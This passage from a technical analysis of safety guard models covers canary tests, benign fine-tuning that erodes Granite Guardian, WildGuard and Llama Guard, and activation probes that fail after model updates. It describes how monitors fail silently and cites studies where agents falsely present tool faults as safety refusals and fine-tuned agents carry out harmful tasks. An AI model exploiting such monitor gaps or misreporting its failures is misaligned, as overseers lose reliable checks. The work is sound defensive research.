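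Wu's system uses the same idea, called "sabotage validation". Whoever adds a new check must break something on purpose and confirm that the check fails. Wu discovered the 67 empty checks this way, because they passed despite deliberate faults they should have caught.

The number of canaries depends on the size of the fall that the operator wants to detect. Suppose the guard's normal recall is p₀ = 85% and the operator wants to know if it has dropped to p₁ = 70%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A standard approximation for the number of harmful prompts is

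n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The numerator is 0.587 + 0.386 = 0.973. Dividing by 0.15 gives 6.49, and squaring that gives about 42 prompts.

With 42 prompts, a healthy guard would miss about six on average. The operator could raise an alarm at 11 or more misses. An exact calculation shows that a healthy guard would set off this alarm about 4% of the time and a weakened one about 76% of the time, slightly less than the approximation gives, because the number of misses must be whole. If the hospital repeated the test the next day with 42 new prompts, the chance of at least one alarm from a weakened guard would rise to 94%.

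A total collapse takes far fewer canary prompts to detect than a small decline. A guard with 85% recall would miss three independent canaries in a row only 0.3% of the time (0.15³), so three misses out of three are strong evidence that something has broken. Detecting a fall in recall from 85% to 80% takes about 340 prompts.

Operators need fewer canaries if they reuse ones that the guard is known to block. If recall falls from 85% to 70%, at least 15 of every 85 items that the guard used to block now get through. With nine randomly chosen items from that group, the chance that at least one gets through is about 83%. This works only if the guard normally gives the same verdict on the same text. It is also less informative if anyone trains or adjusts the guard on those nine items, because the guard may then block them and still miss similar ones.

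### The limits of canaries

Canaries measure recall only on the kinds of harm they sample. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of one set of harmful examples but only 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, with false-block rates of 9% and 10%. An operator who drew every canary from the first set would see a steady 85% while nearly half of injections like those in AgentDojo got through. The hospital would need separate canaries for wrong drugs, leaked records and hidden instructions, with about 42 of each to detect a fall from 85% to 70% in that category. Recall on new kinds of attack would still go unmeasured until somebody added examples of them.

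The route a canary takes also affects what it tests. Canaries sent straight to the guard test the model but not the parser or the code that acts on the verdict. Skyvern's policy check would pass such a test every time, because it does return a denial. Canaries sent only through the system's main input don't test the guards on handoffs or tool calls. If canaries run only at night, they may miss timeouts that happen when the system is busy.

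Testers also need to confirm that the guard itself blocked the canary. The agent may have refused it on its own, which would hide a broken guard. An agent may also describe a technical fault as a safety decision. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested agents with tools that had silently stopped working. With neutral instructions, the agents presented the fault as a safety refusal in 0.25% of cases. With instructions that emphasised safety, they did so in 3.95%, mostly with sensitive tools such as those for medical records. A hospital assistant handles sensitive records and very likely has safety instructions, so its refusals are poor evidence that the guard works. Staff should check the guard's own log.

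Harmful canaries alone can't reveal a guard that blocks everything. A system that fails closed would block every canary during an outage and appear to have perfect recall. Adding a few harmless requests to each batch solves this, since a working guard should let nearly all of them through.

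## What harmless fine-tuning did to three guard models

A canary test can show that a guard has become less accurate, but not why. One possible cause is benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data. For example, the hospital might train Llama Guard 3 on clinical text so that it stops flagging medical advice.

Researchers first found that harmless data could weaken safety in chat models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with ordinary answers. After one pass through the data, the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarises later work on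 chat models, including evidence that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most damage.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens to guards. Their main result is that Granite Guardian stopped refusing harmful requests altogether. However, their tests did not use the guards' verdicts, and the published figures are also consistent with a much more mundane explanation for the loss of refusals.

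### The fine-tuning runs

Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion parameters), Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and WildGuard (7 billion), each for three passes over 2,000 randomly chosen Alpaca examples. To save memory, they stored the frozen weights in a compressed 4-bit form. They added LoRA adapters to all the attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a model's weights. With 32 examples per update, each guard received about 188 updates.

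An Alpaca example might ask for tips on staying healthy and give a short list as the answer. None of the examples is meant to teach a guard to classify. The training rewards a guard for answering instructions, although its job is to judge whether content is safe.

Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers scored each guard's outputs on 20 harmful prompts and measured its internal activations on a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts. They also tested WildGuard on four public collections of harmful requests.

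### Finding the "safety directions"

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard use 4,096 numbers per token, so each list is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. If harmful prompts tend to land in one region of that space and harmless prompts in another, later parts of the model can use the difference to choose a verdict.

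Hossain and colleagues looked for the directions that separate the two regions. They worked with the activations at the last token of each prompt, because by then the model has read the whole text. For each layer they studied, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts through the original guard and record the activations h₀(x) for each prompt x.
2. Average the activations in each class to get μₕ (harmful) and μ_b (harmless, or benign). The difference Δμ = μₕ − μ_b points from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one.
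3. Subtract from each prompt's activations the average of its own class. Stack the 80 results as rows of a matrix, and add 32 identical rows, each equal to 5Δμ.
4. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions in a matrix and ranks them by how much of its total squared length lies along each. Keep the first 32 directions as the rows of a new matrix, U.

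Hossain and colleagues call the space spanned by these 32 directions the "safety subspace". They compute it from the original guard and keep it fixed while the guard changes.

The extra rows in step 3 add 32 × 5² = 800 times the squared length of Δμ to the matrix. Based on the published figures for Granite Guardian's last layer, that is roughly 95% of the matrix's total squared length, so the first direction in U must lie very close to the line between the two class averages.

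The name fits the other 31 directions less well. Step 3 removes the difference between the class averages from the 80 prompt rows, so those rows reflect only how prompts vary within a class, for instance in topic or length. The prompts also repeat, leaving 38 distinct harmful ones and 20 distinct harmless ones, which can vary in at most 37 + 19 + 1 = 57 directions. A subspace with 32 of those directions captures much of how the prompts differ from one another. This is an inference from the published method, but Hossain and colleagues describe all 32 directions as the ones that best discriminate between harmful and harmless prompts.

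### Measuring the change

Let h(x) be the activations for prompt x after fine-tuning and h₀(x) those before. Drift is the average distance that activations move within the safety subspace:

drift = average of ‖U(h(x) − h₀(x))‖.

The drift ratio divides this by the average distance that activations move in the whole space:

drift ratio = drift / average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖.

A ratio near 1 means that nearly all the movement lies along the 32 directions.

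Neither number shows whether the two classes are still apart. For that the researchers use the class distance, ‖μₕ − μ_b‖, and the Fisher score, which divides it by the spread of the classes:

Fisher score = ‖μₕ − μ_b‖ / (σₕ + σ_b).

Here σₕ and σ_b are the average distances of harmful and harmless prompts from their own class averages. (The researchers add a tiny constant to the denominators of the drift ratio and the Fisher score to avoid dividing by zero.)

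A two-dimensional example shows how drift differs from the Fisher score. Suppose the harmful average is at (6, 0), the harmless average is at (0, 0), and each class has a spread of 2. The Fisher score is 6/4 = 1.5. If fine-tuning moves every point by (3, 4), the drift is 5 but the Fisher score is still 1.5. If it moves only the harmful points, by (−6, 0), the average drift is 3, but the class averages coincide and the Fisher score falls to 0.

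The last main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among prompts before and after training. Put the activations of n prompts into the rows of a matrix X. Each entry of K = XXᵀ then measures how alike two prompts are inside the model. Let L be the same table for the other version of the model, and let H be the matrix that subtracts averages. Then

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

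CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)).

CKA is 1 if the two versions arrange the prompts in the same pattern, even if fine-tuning has rotated, shifted or uniformly enlarged that pattern. Hossain and colleagues computed CKA on 64 of the 80 prompts.

### What happened to the outputs

The researchers sorted outputs by keyword. They counted an output as a refusal if it explicitly declined, as compliance if it provided harmful content, and as ambiguous if it did neither.

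| Guard | Refusals | Compliance | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 15% → 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0% → 5% | 65% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% → 15% | 5% → 10% | 90% → 75% |

These percentages come from 20 prompts, so one prompt is worth five points. The table below gives the counts with 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method):

| Guard | Refusals before | Refusals after |
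|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 17 of 20 (64–95%) | 0 of 20 (0–16%) |
| WildGuard | 7 of 20 (18–57%) | 1 of 20 (1–24%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 of 20 (1–24%) | 3 of 20 (5–36%) |

Granite Guardian's fall is far too large to be chance. Llama Guard's rise is only two prompts, so it could easily be chance. WildGuard's result is borderline. It refused seven prompts before fine-tuning and one afterwards. If the researchers used the same 20 prompts both times, an exact sign test gives p = 0.03 if that one prompt was among the original seven, and p = 0.07 if it wasn't.

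The intervals also don't account for variation between runs. Hossain and colleagues give one set of results for each guard and don't mention repeat runs, so it is unclear how much the results would change with a different 2,000 examples or a different random seed.

### What happened inside the guards

At the last layer they examined, the researchers found these changes:

| Measure | Granite Guardian | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
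|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 48.64 | 17.21 | 45.99 |
| Drift ratio | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Cosine similarity to original | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.97 → 1.01 | 0.62 → 0.47 |
| Class distance | 12.19 → 0.00 | 11.03 → 7.94 | 12.34 → 9.97 |
| CKA with original | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Cosine similarity compares the direction of a prompt's activations before and after, and is 1 if the direction is unchanged.

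Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA and the Fisher score predict a guard's safety better than drift does, and they recommend both as early warnings. Granite Guardian fits this conclusion, because it lost its separation and its refusals together. WildGuard supports the view that drift alone is a poor predictor, because it drifted the least of the three and still lost most of its refusals.

But the recommended measures do no better on WildGuard. Its Fisher score rose slightly while its refusals fell from seven to one. Its CKA matched Llama Guard's, although the two guards' refusals moved in opposite directions. The researchers cite the fall in WildGuard's class distance as a sign of erosion. But by the published figures, the combined spread of the two classes shrank by about 31% and the distance between them by 28%, so the classes were as far apart relative to their spread as before.

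Hossain and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning disrupted WildGuard's "decision function above the subspace", the later computation that turns the separation into an output. After the last layer, little remains except the output layer, which converts activations into token probabilities, and the adapters did not alter it. Fine-tuning may have rotated the activations so that the unchanged output layer no longer turned the separation into the correct output, but the published measures are not enough to confirm this.

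### Refusals are not verdicts

A working guard returns a label. Llama Guard, for example, outputs "unsafe" with category codes. This output neither declines a request nor provides harmful content, so it would count as ambiguous under the researchers' definitions.

This probably explains why the intact Llama Guard scored 90% ambiguous and only 5% refusals. In its own tests, Meta found that Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of harmful English prompts. Padhi and colleagues measured 61% on a mixture of public benchmarks. Both figures are far above 5%, so the refusal score evidently did not measure the guard's verdicts. A change in that score is therefore weak evidence of whether Llama Guard became better or worse at its job.

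Granite Guardian's 85% is puzzling for a different reason, because with its prescribed template the guard outputs only "Yes" or "No". The scorer may have counted "Yes" as a refusal, or the researchers may have sent the prompts without the template, as they would to a chatbot, and received chatbot-style replies.

The second possibility would explain the gap between the guards. Padhi and colleagues built Granite Guardian from the chat version of Granite 3.0. They found this worked better than starting from the base version, and suspected the reason was the safety training that chat models usually get. Meta built Llama Guard 3 from a pretrained model that had not been trained to chat. A guard built on a chat model may well have kept that model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, while one built on a pretrained model had less of that tendency to begin with.

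If so, the fall from 85% to 0% reflects the loss of Granite Guardian's conversational style. The guard may also have lost its ability to classify, but the score doesn't measure that. Hossain and colleagues don't publish the keyword list or the prompt format, so this reading is an inference from the published tables and the guards' documentation.

They argue that ambiguous outputs are dangerous in themselves, because software that expects a clear answer could let garbled text through. Whether it does depends on the parser. Mozilla.ai's documentation describes a wrapper for Llama Guard that marks an item as valid unless the guard's output contains the word "unsafe". If the guard produced gibberish, that wrapper would let everything through without an error. A parser that fails closed would block everything instead.

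### Granite Guardian's exact zeros

After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian's CKA, Fisher score, cosine similarity and class distance were all 0.00. Hossain and colleagues interpret this to mean that fine-tuning completely destroyed the boundary between harmful and harmless. The zeros could also appear if the fine-tuned model were numerically broken.

A model can break in this way when a calculation exceeds the largest value its number format can hold. The software then produces infinity or "not a number", which spreads through the later layers. Analysis code often replaces these invalid values with zeros so it can finish. If that happened here, h(x) would be zero for every prompt. The two class averages would be equal, so the class distance and the Fisher score would be zero. The numerator of CKA would also be zero, and code that guards against division by zero would typically report both CKA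 and cosine similarity as zero.

If h(x) = 0, drift would still look normal, because its formula reduces to the average of ‖Uh₀(x)‖, which depends only on the original guard. The drift of 48.64 and the ratio of 0.77 could therefore be properties of Granite Guardian before fine-tuning.

The outputs also fit this explanation. Alpaca trains a model to give fluent answers, so a guard fine-tuned on it would naturally start to answer requests. WildGuard and Llama Guard each gave one more compliant output than before. Granite Guardian neither refused nor complied on any of the 20 prompts, and Hossain and colleagues describe such outputs as off-topic and incoherent.

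The zero for CKA is especially odd because the usual estimate of CKA is too high when a model has many more dimensions than there are prompts. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates this bias and a correction for it. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, generated two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 dimensions. The usual estimate of the CKA between the two sets was 0.976, and the corrected estimate was 0.001.

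For random vectors of this kind, the usual estimate is roughly d/(d + n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of samples. With 64 prompts, that gives 0.98 for 4,096 dimensions and 0.94 for 1,000. The formula is only a guide, because real activations are less evenly spread than random vectors. But even a badly scrambled model would probably score well above zero, as long as its activations varied from prompt to prompt. A score of 0.00 suggests that the activations barely varied, unless Hossain and colleagues used the corrected estimate, which they don't mention.

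Tang and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of seven models and found an average CKA of 0.843 with the usual estimate. Pairs of unrelated models averaged 0.718. The 0.83 for WildGuard and Llama Guard is therefore close to what ordinary further training produces, although Tang and colleagues used different prompts and a middle layer.

Other published details give mixed evidence of a numerical fault. In a plot by Hossain and colleagues, the distance between Granite Guardian's class averages falls from 20.39 to 0.04. If the plot and the table describe the same run, the nonzero distance suggests that the activations were not all identical, which counts against the simplest kind of numerical fault. But the plot must use a different scale or projection from the table, which gives 12.19 for the same guard before fine-tuning. A heat map of drift by layer appears to show a value for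 the fine-tuned Granite Guardian at only one of the four layers examined, and invalid numbers could explain the gaps.

Judging from the published figures, a numerical fault is therefore possible, but nobody has established it. Hossain and colleagues do not report counting the invalid values in the activations, which would take a line or two of code.

### WildGuard's attack success rate

In WildGuard's other test, Hossain and colleagues used many more prompts, all harmful requests from four public benchmarks, and had Llama Guard 3 judge the results. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeeded. The counts in the last column are the smallest plausible ones that reproduce the published percentages.

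| Benchmark | Before | After | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 14.0% | 27.0% | 14 and 27 of 100 |
| HarmBench | 6.2% | 9.4% | 6 and 9 of 96 |
| JailbreakBench | 7.0% | 13.0% | 7 and 13 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 9.4% | 18.8% | 9 and 18 of 96 |
| Overall | 9.2% | 17.1% | 36 and 67 of 392 |

If those counts are right, the overall rise of 7.9 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 13 points. Fine-tuning almost certainly changed the output of this copy of WildGuard.

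The results by type of harm are much less certain, because each of the 22 categories seems to contain only 10 or 16 prompts. Hossain and colleagues write that the rate rose in 14 categories, but their table shows a rise in 11, no change in nine and a fall in two. In five of the 11, the rise was a single prompt. The largest rise was in malware and hacking, from one success in 10 prompts to four.

The more basic problem is that the attack success rate scores WildGuard as if it were a chatbot. An attack on a guard succeeds when the guard labels a harmful request as harmless. If WildGuard wrote "Harmful request: no" about a request for a bomb recipe, it would have failed completely, but a judge that looks for harmful content would probably record a failed attack because the sentence itself is harmless. So neither the 17.1% nor the 9.2% is the rate at which WildGuard missed harmful requests.

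The rise most likely happened because WildGuard began to answer some harmful requests instead of classifying them, as its new training encouraged. That would be a problem for an operator, because an answer contains no verdict for the parser to read. The judge, Llama Guard 3, may also account for some of the increase. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it sometimes labels even meaningless answers to harmful requests as unsafe.

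### The specialisation hypothesis

Hossain and colleagues explain Granite Guardian's collapse with what they call the specialisation hypothesis. A guard model performs only one task, so its training may encode the difference between harmful and harmless in a few directions. This makes classification efficient, but a small disturbance to those directions is enough to ruin the model's ability to classify. A model whose training spread the same information over many directions would lose only part of it.

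The idea is plausible because it resembles catastrophic forgetting, a well-known effect in which training a network on a new task overwrites what it needs for an old one. The researchers' main evidence is that Granite Guardian lost more refusals than chat models did in earlier work, and that 77% of the change in its activations lay in the safety subspace.

The comparison with chat models is doubtful. Hossain and colleagues compare Granite Guardian's 85-point fall with a fall of about 55 points, which they attribute to Qi and colleagues. In Qi and colleagues' main Alpaca results, the rate of harmful answers rose by 26.3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15.8 points for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Another of their experiments produced a rise of 54.2 points, but it was a deliberate attack using ten examples written to make the model "absolutely obedient". The 55 could also come from a chart of extra Alpaca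 runs with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, which generally did more damage.

Wherever the figure of 55 came from, it can't be fairly compared with the guards' results, because Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how harmful the answers were, while Hossain and colleagues counted refusals by keyword. A fair comparison would put a chat model through the same 188 updates and score it the same way as the guards, but Hossain and colleagues didn't test a chat model.

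The drift ratio is also weak evidence of concentration. It is a ratio of lengths, so by Pythagoras, a movement of length 1 with a component of 0.77 inside the subspace has a component of about 0.64 outside it, not 0.23. All three ratios are far above the 0.09 that random movement would give in a space of 4,096 dimensions (√(32/4,096)). But the subspace consists mostly of the directions in which prompts vary most, so a change in how a model processes prompts could easily show up there even if it had nothing to do with safety.

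The order of the ratios matches the hypothesis. Granite Guardian has the highest ratio and lost the most refusals, WildGuard is second on both, and Llama Guard has the lowest ratio and lost none. But with only three guards, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six, and Granite Guardian's ratio is the one that a numerical fault would make meaningless.

Hossain and colleagues also never measured the concentration of safety information independently of the damage it is meant to explain. They describe Llama Guard's safety information as more widely distributed because fine-tuning damaged the guard less, which assumes the conclusion. To measure concentration independently, a researcher could remove directions from each guard's activations one at a time, before any fine-tuning, and count how many must go before the guard can no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.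 The researcher could then use these counts to predict which guards fine-tuning will damage most.

Even if the prediction proved correct, three guards would be too few to establish the cause, because these three also differ in other ways. Granite Guardian is the smallest, with about a quarter of Llama Guard's parameters, and its developers started from a chat model. Either difference might make it more fragile, even if its safety directions were not concentrated.

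### Testing the verdicts directly

A better experiment would give each guard its own template and read the label it returns. For Granite Guardian, Padhi and colleagues describe a score based on token probabilities rather than the generated text. The software takes the 20 most likely first tokens, adds up the probabilities of those containing "yes" and those containing "no", and converts the two sums into a probability of risk. Comparing that probability before and after fine-tuning would show whether the guard still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even if it had also started to chat. If neither word appeared among the 20 tokens, the guard would have stopped returning labels.

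Like a canary test, this test would need harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. All 20 prompts in the refusal test were harmful. Published results already provide a baseline for the intact guards. On the public benchmarks that Padhi and colleagues combined, the 2-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian had 75% recall and 61% precision, while Llama Guard 3 had 61% recall and 86% precision.

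## Whether tuning a guard together with its agent is dangerous

Hossain and colleagues draw a wider warning from their three-guard experiment. They say that it exposes a weakness in the "standard agentic deployment practice" of co-fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning a guard as part of the same specialisation as its agent. Their argument runs as follows:

1. When a team specialises an agent for a field such as medicine or law, it specialises the agent's guard too.
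2. Training on harmless data weakens a guard's ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones.
3. The team doesn't notice the loss.
4. Co-fine-tuning is therefore dangerous.

### Why teams specialise guards

A general filter can block text that professionals need to write. *Azure OpenAI* (Müller, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes software that turns doctors' dictation into clinical notes. When Müller's team extended it to psychologists and psychiatrists, Microsoft's filter kept blocking phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied", which clinicians have to record. A Microsoft moderator replied that the system can't inherently distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. The replies recommended that clinicians review the text first and that the team apply for an exemption. The post shows why a team might want a specialised guard, but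 nobody suggested training a filter on clinical notes, so it isn't evidence that teams build such guards.

General guards also miss harm expressed in professional language, as Kang and colleagues found in several fields. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for ways to hide risk. The researchers, some of whom work at the Korean bank KakaoBank, trained their own guard for finance, medicine and law.

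Inan and colleagues at Meta encouraged researchers to fine-tune Llama Guard, and did so themselves on ToxicChat, a labelled set of chatbot conversations. Llama Guard trained on 20% of the data did about as well as the ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

None of this shows that the practice is "standard", and Hossain and colleagues cite no survey or documentation to support the word. *LiSA* (2026), a paper on improving guards without retraining, describes most guards as largely fixed once they are in use, and says repeated training is often impractical because failures are sparse and users report them only occasionally. Hossain and colleagues themselves call guards a static layer. Tuning could be standard and guards still static if teams tune a guard once before deployment and then leave it alone. Some teams may not need to tune at all, since an administrator can put a new policy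 in Llama Guard's prompt, as *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) points out.

The warning would still matter if only a few teams tuned their guards, provided that tuning really does the damage.

### Harmless training in chat models and agents

The three-guard experiment is weak evidence of such damage, because the guards were trained on general instructions and their verdicts were never scored. Most other evidence comes from models that answer users or act for them. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training chat models on everyday instructions could make them answer harmful requests more often. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attacks on LLaMA2-7B succeeded 66% of the time after the model was trained on school maths problems, and 46% after it was trained on code.

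Vishnubhotla and colleagues found much smaller effects with the same maths problems. They fine-tuned four newer models on five harmless datasets, gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. The most accurate maths-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 6.9% of the prompts, up from 5.1% before training, while Qwen3 4B's rate fell from 27% to 8.5%. The choice of prompts could also reverse the result, as the maths-trained Llama was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. The two papers' percentages aren't comparable because they used different models, prompts and measures, but the effect of harmless training on safety clearly varies.

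Training a model to act as an agent has had more consistent effects. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on harmless web or coding tasks. They then tested the models on other harmless tasks and on harmful ones, such as buying cocaine from an online shop. The table shows some of the results before and after fine-tuning:

| Agent | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
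|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 33% → 64% | 26% → 7% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5% → 17% | 21% → 55% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 49% → 60% | 3% → 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coding | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

(The paper's introduction gives a rise of 38 points in harmful tasks for the Llama web agent, but the results table gives 31.5.)

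Some of the increase in harm comes from greater competence. GLM-4 refused as often as before, but the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose by 34 percentage points, presumably because it had learned to operate websites. The Llama coding agent is a clearer case of lost safety because it refused less often and did more harm without getting better at harmless tasks.

### From refusals to verdicts

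These results apply only partly to guards. A guard doesn't carry out tasks, so it can't become better at doing harm. And while an agent has to recognise a harmful request and then decline it, a guard only has to recognise and flag it.

Fine-tuned agents seem to keep much of their ability to recognise harm. Before fine-tuning, every refusal by the Llama web agent began with "I cannot". When asked to buy cocaine, the original model gave "I" a 77% probability as its first token, while the fine-tuned agent gave 99% to "#", which begins the description of an action. But Hahm and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and it still gave high scores to explicitly harmful words in the agent's input, such as "hacking tools". Adding the probe's direction to the agent's activations raised refusals on the harmful web tasks from 0% to 96%. This is weaker evidence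 of recognition, because the same intervention can also make an agent refuse harmless tasks.

If fine-tuning mostly changes how a model begins its reply, a guard might still be able to detect danger. But a guard gives its verdict in its first few tokens, and that verdict can miss a danger that is detectable in the guard's activations. Jiao and Anderson found this in guards that they hadn't retrained. They compared pairs of trajectories that were identical except for the description of the tool that the agent called, which made one of the two unsafe. The guards' scores picked out the unsafe trajectory no better than chance, but a simple reading of the guards' activations picked it out up to 94% of the time.

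### What the labels teach

No example in the Alpaca dataset requires the model to judge whether something is safe. It would make more sense to train a medical guard on items labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and models trained that way have become better guards.

Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard on 56,653 labelled items, of which about 19,900 came from finance, medicine and law. On a test labelled by experts in those fields, it beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses, and it remained competitive on eight public benchmarks. Because nearly two thirds of the training items were general, the result doesn't show the effect of training on medical items alone.

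Jiao and Anderson fully fine-tuned two general models on labelled trajectories from six benchmarks. On new trajectories from the same benchmarks, the models averaged about 84% and 86% macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes), compared with 62% for the best existing guard. Such gains may not extend to unfamiliar harm. They also trained a lighter classifier on the activations of one of the original models, and its average dropped from 86% to 66% on benchmarks left out of its training, compared with 61% for the best existing guard.

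Labelled data can still damage a guard if every label is "safe". Suppose the hospital collects 2,000 psychiatric notes that its guard wrongly blocked, labels them all "safe" and trains the guard on them. Hossain and colleagues didn't test this case, though it is closer than Alpaca to the practice they describe, in which teams tune guards on "entirely benign" material from their own field to improve classification.

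Let s be the guard's score for an item, and let its probability of "unsafe" be σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The training loss for an item labelled "safe" is −log(1 − σ(s)), whose slope is σ(s). The slope is always positive, so if every example is labelled "safe", every example pushes its own score down. The risk is that the guard can reduce its loss by calling everything safe, without learning what a psychiatric note looks like.

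Suppose training lowers every score by 3. A harmless note that the guard used to block with a score of 1 (73% unsafe) now scores −2 (12%) and passes. A harmful request that used to score 2 (88%) now scores −1 (27%) and also passes. Real training wouldn't move every score equally, and the guard might learn to lower only the scores of harmless notes. Adding harmful clinical requests labelled "unsafe" to the training data would penalise it for lowering their scores as well.

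The claim that harmless tuning weakens guards is plausible when the tuning data contains no verdicts, or only "safe" ones. The available results suggest the claim is wrong when the data is a balanced set of labelled examples.

### Would the team notice?

The hospital in this example would probably check whether psychiatric notes now pass. They would, so the tuning would look like a complete success. Any test that measures only the problem the team set out to fix has this weakness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that accuracy on the training task was a similarly poor guide to safety in chat models. Accuracy generally rose with each pass through the data, so a developer would probably choose the last version. Harmful responses, however, generally increased in the first two passes and then declined.

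A total collapse would be much easier to notice. Unless the parser failed open, the guard would block everything, and doctors would complain within minutes. The loss most likely to go unnoticed is a moderate one, where the guard still returns correctly formatted verdicts but gets more of them wrong.

The team also knows when fine-tuning happened, which is not true of most causes of silent failure. If it runs canary tests before and after, it has a good chance of catching a substantial loss. Whether the loss goes unnoticed therefore depends more on the team's testing than on the fine-tuning.

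### Four ways to couple a guard to its agent

"Tuning a guard together with its agent" can describe several arrangements, which carry different risks:

| Arrangement | What changes when the team specialises the agent |
|---|---|
| Same data, separate weights | The agent's weights and, in a separate training run, the guard's |
| Guard reads the agent's activations | The guard's input |
| Shared weights | The weights that the guard runs on, even if nobody trains the guard |
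| Unchanged guard | Only the agent's behaviour |

If the guard and agent have separate weights, training the agent can't damage the guard. Any damage comes from the guard's own training and would be the same if the team hadn't trained the agent. Hossain and colleagues trained only guards, so their experiment provides no evidence about tuning the two together.

The combination matters because both barriers can weaken in the same release. Suppose a guard misses 20% of harmful web tasks, and the Llama web agent carries out 33% of those that reach it. About 6.6% of harmful tasks then succeed. Fine-tuning the agent raises its share to 64%, and the total to 12.9%. If fine-tuning also doubles the guard's miss rate, the total is 25.8%. (The guard's miss rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the agent treats the missed tasks like any others.)

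Even without a good experiment, there are fairly strong reasons not to tune a guard on its agent's training data. Tuning on that data trains a model to complete tasks, and the data contains no safety verdicts. There is little reason to avoid tuning the guard on its own balanced, labelled data.

### Guards that read the agent's activations

Some guards are probes that read the agent's activations instead of its text. For a prompt x, a typical probe computes

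s(x) = w · z(x) + b,

where z(x) is the agent's activations at one layer after rescaling, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. The probe flags the prompt if s(x) reaches a threshold T. This is cheap, because the agent has to compute its activations anyway. But the developer fitted w, b and T to the original agent. Fine-tuning the agent changes z(x), and the probe goes on using the old numbers.

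In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models to detect harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models and scored the unchanged probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

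Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused a big drop in only 1.9% of 840 tests. LoRA fine-tuning caused a big drop in 43% of tests, and LoRA on top of a quantised model did so in 54%. About 14% of the probes tested after fine-tuning had an AUC below 0.70, which Duan counts as no longer usable. Across all updates, probes for private information were the most fragile, with big drops in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmful-request probes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of roughly 8 to 10 AUC points on another model after similar fine-tuning.

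The updated models usually still encoded the information, but in a different form. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

AUC can miss a serious failure because it measures only the order of the scores. Suppose a probe flags prompts that score above 4.5, and three harmful prompts score 5, 6 and 7 while three harmless ones score 1, 2 and 3. If an update lowers every score by 2, the AUC is still perfect because the harmful prompts still score highest, but the probe now flags only one of the three harmful prompts.

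Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that the share of harmful prompts flagged by their frozen probe fell from 74% to 37% when Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2. The probe's AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

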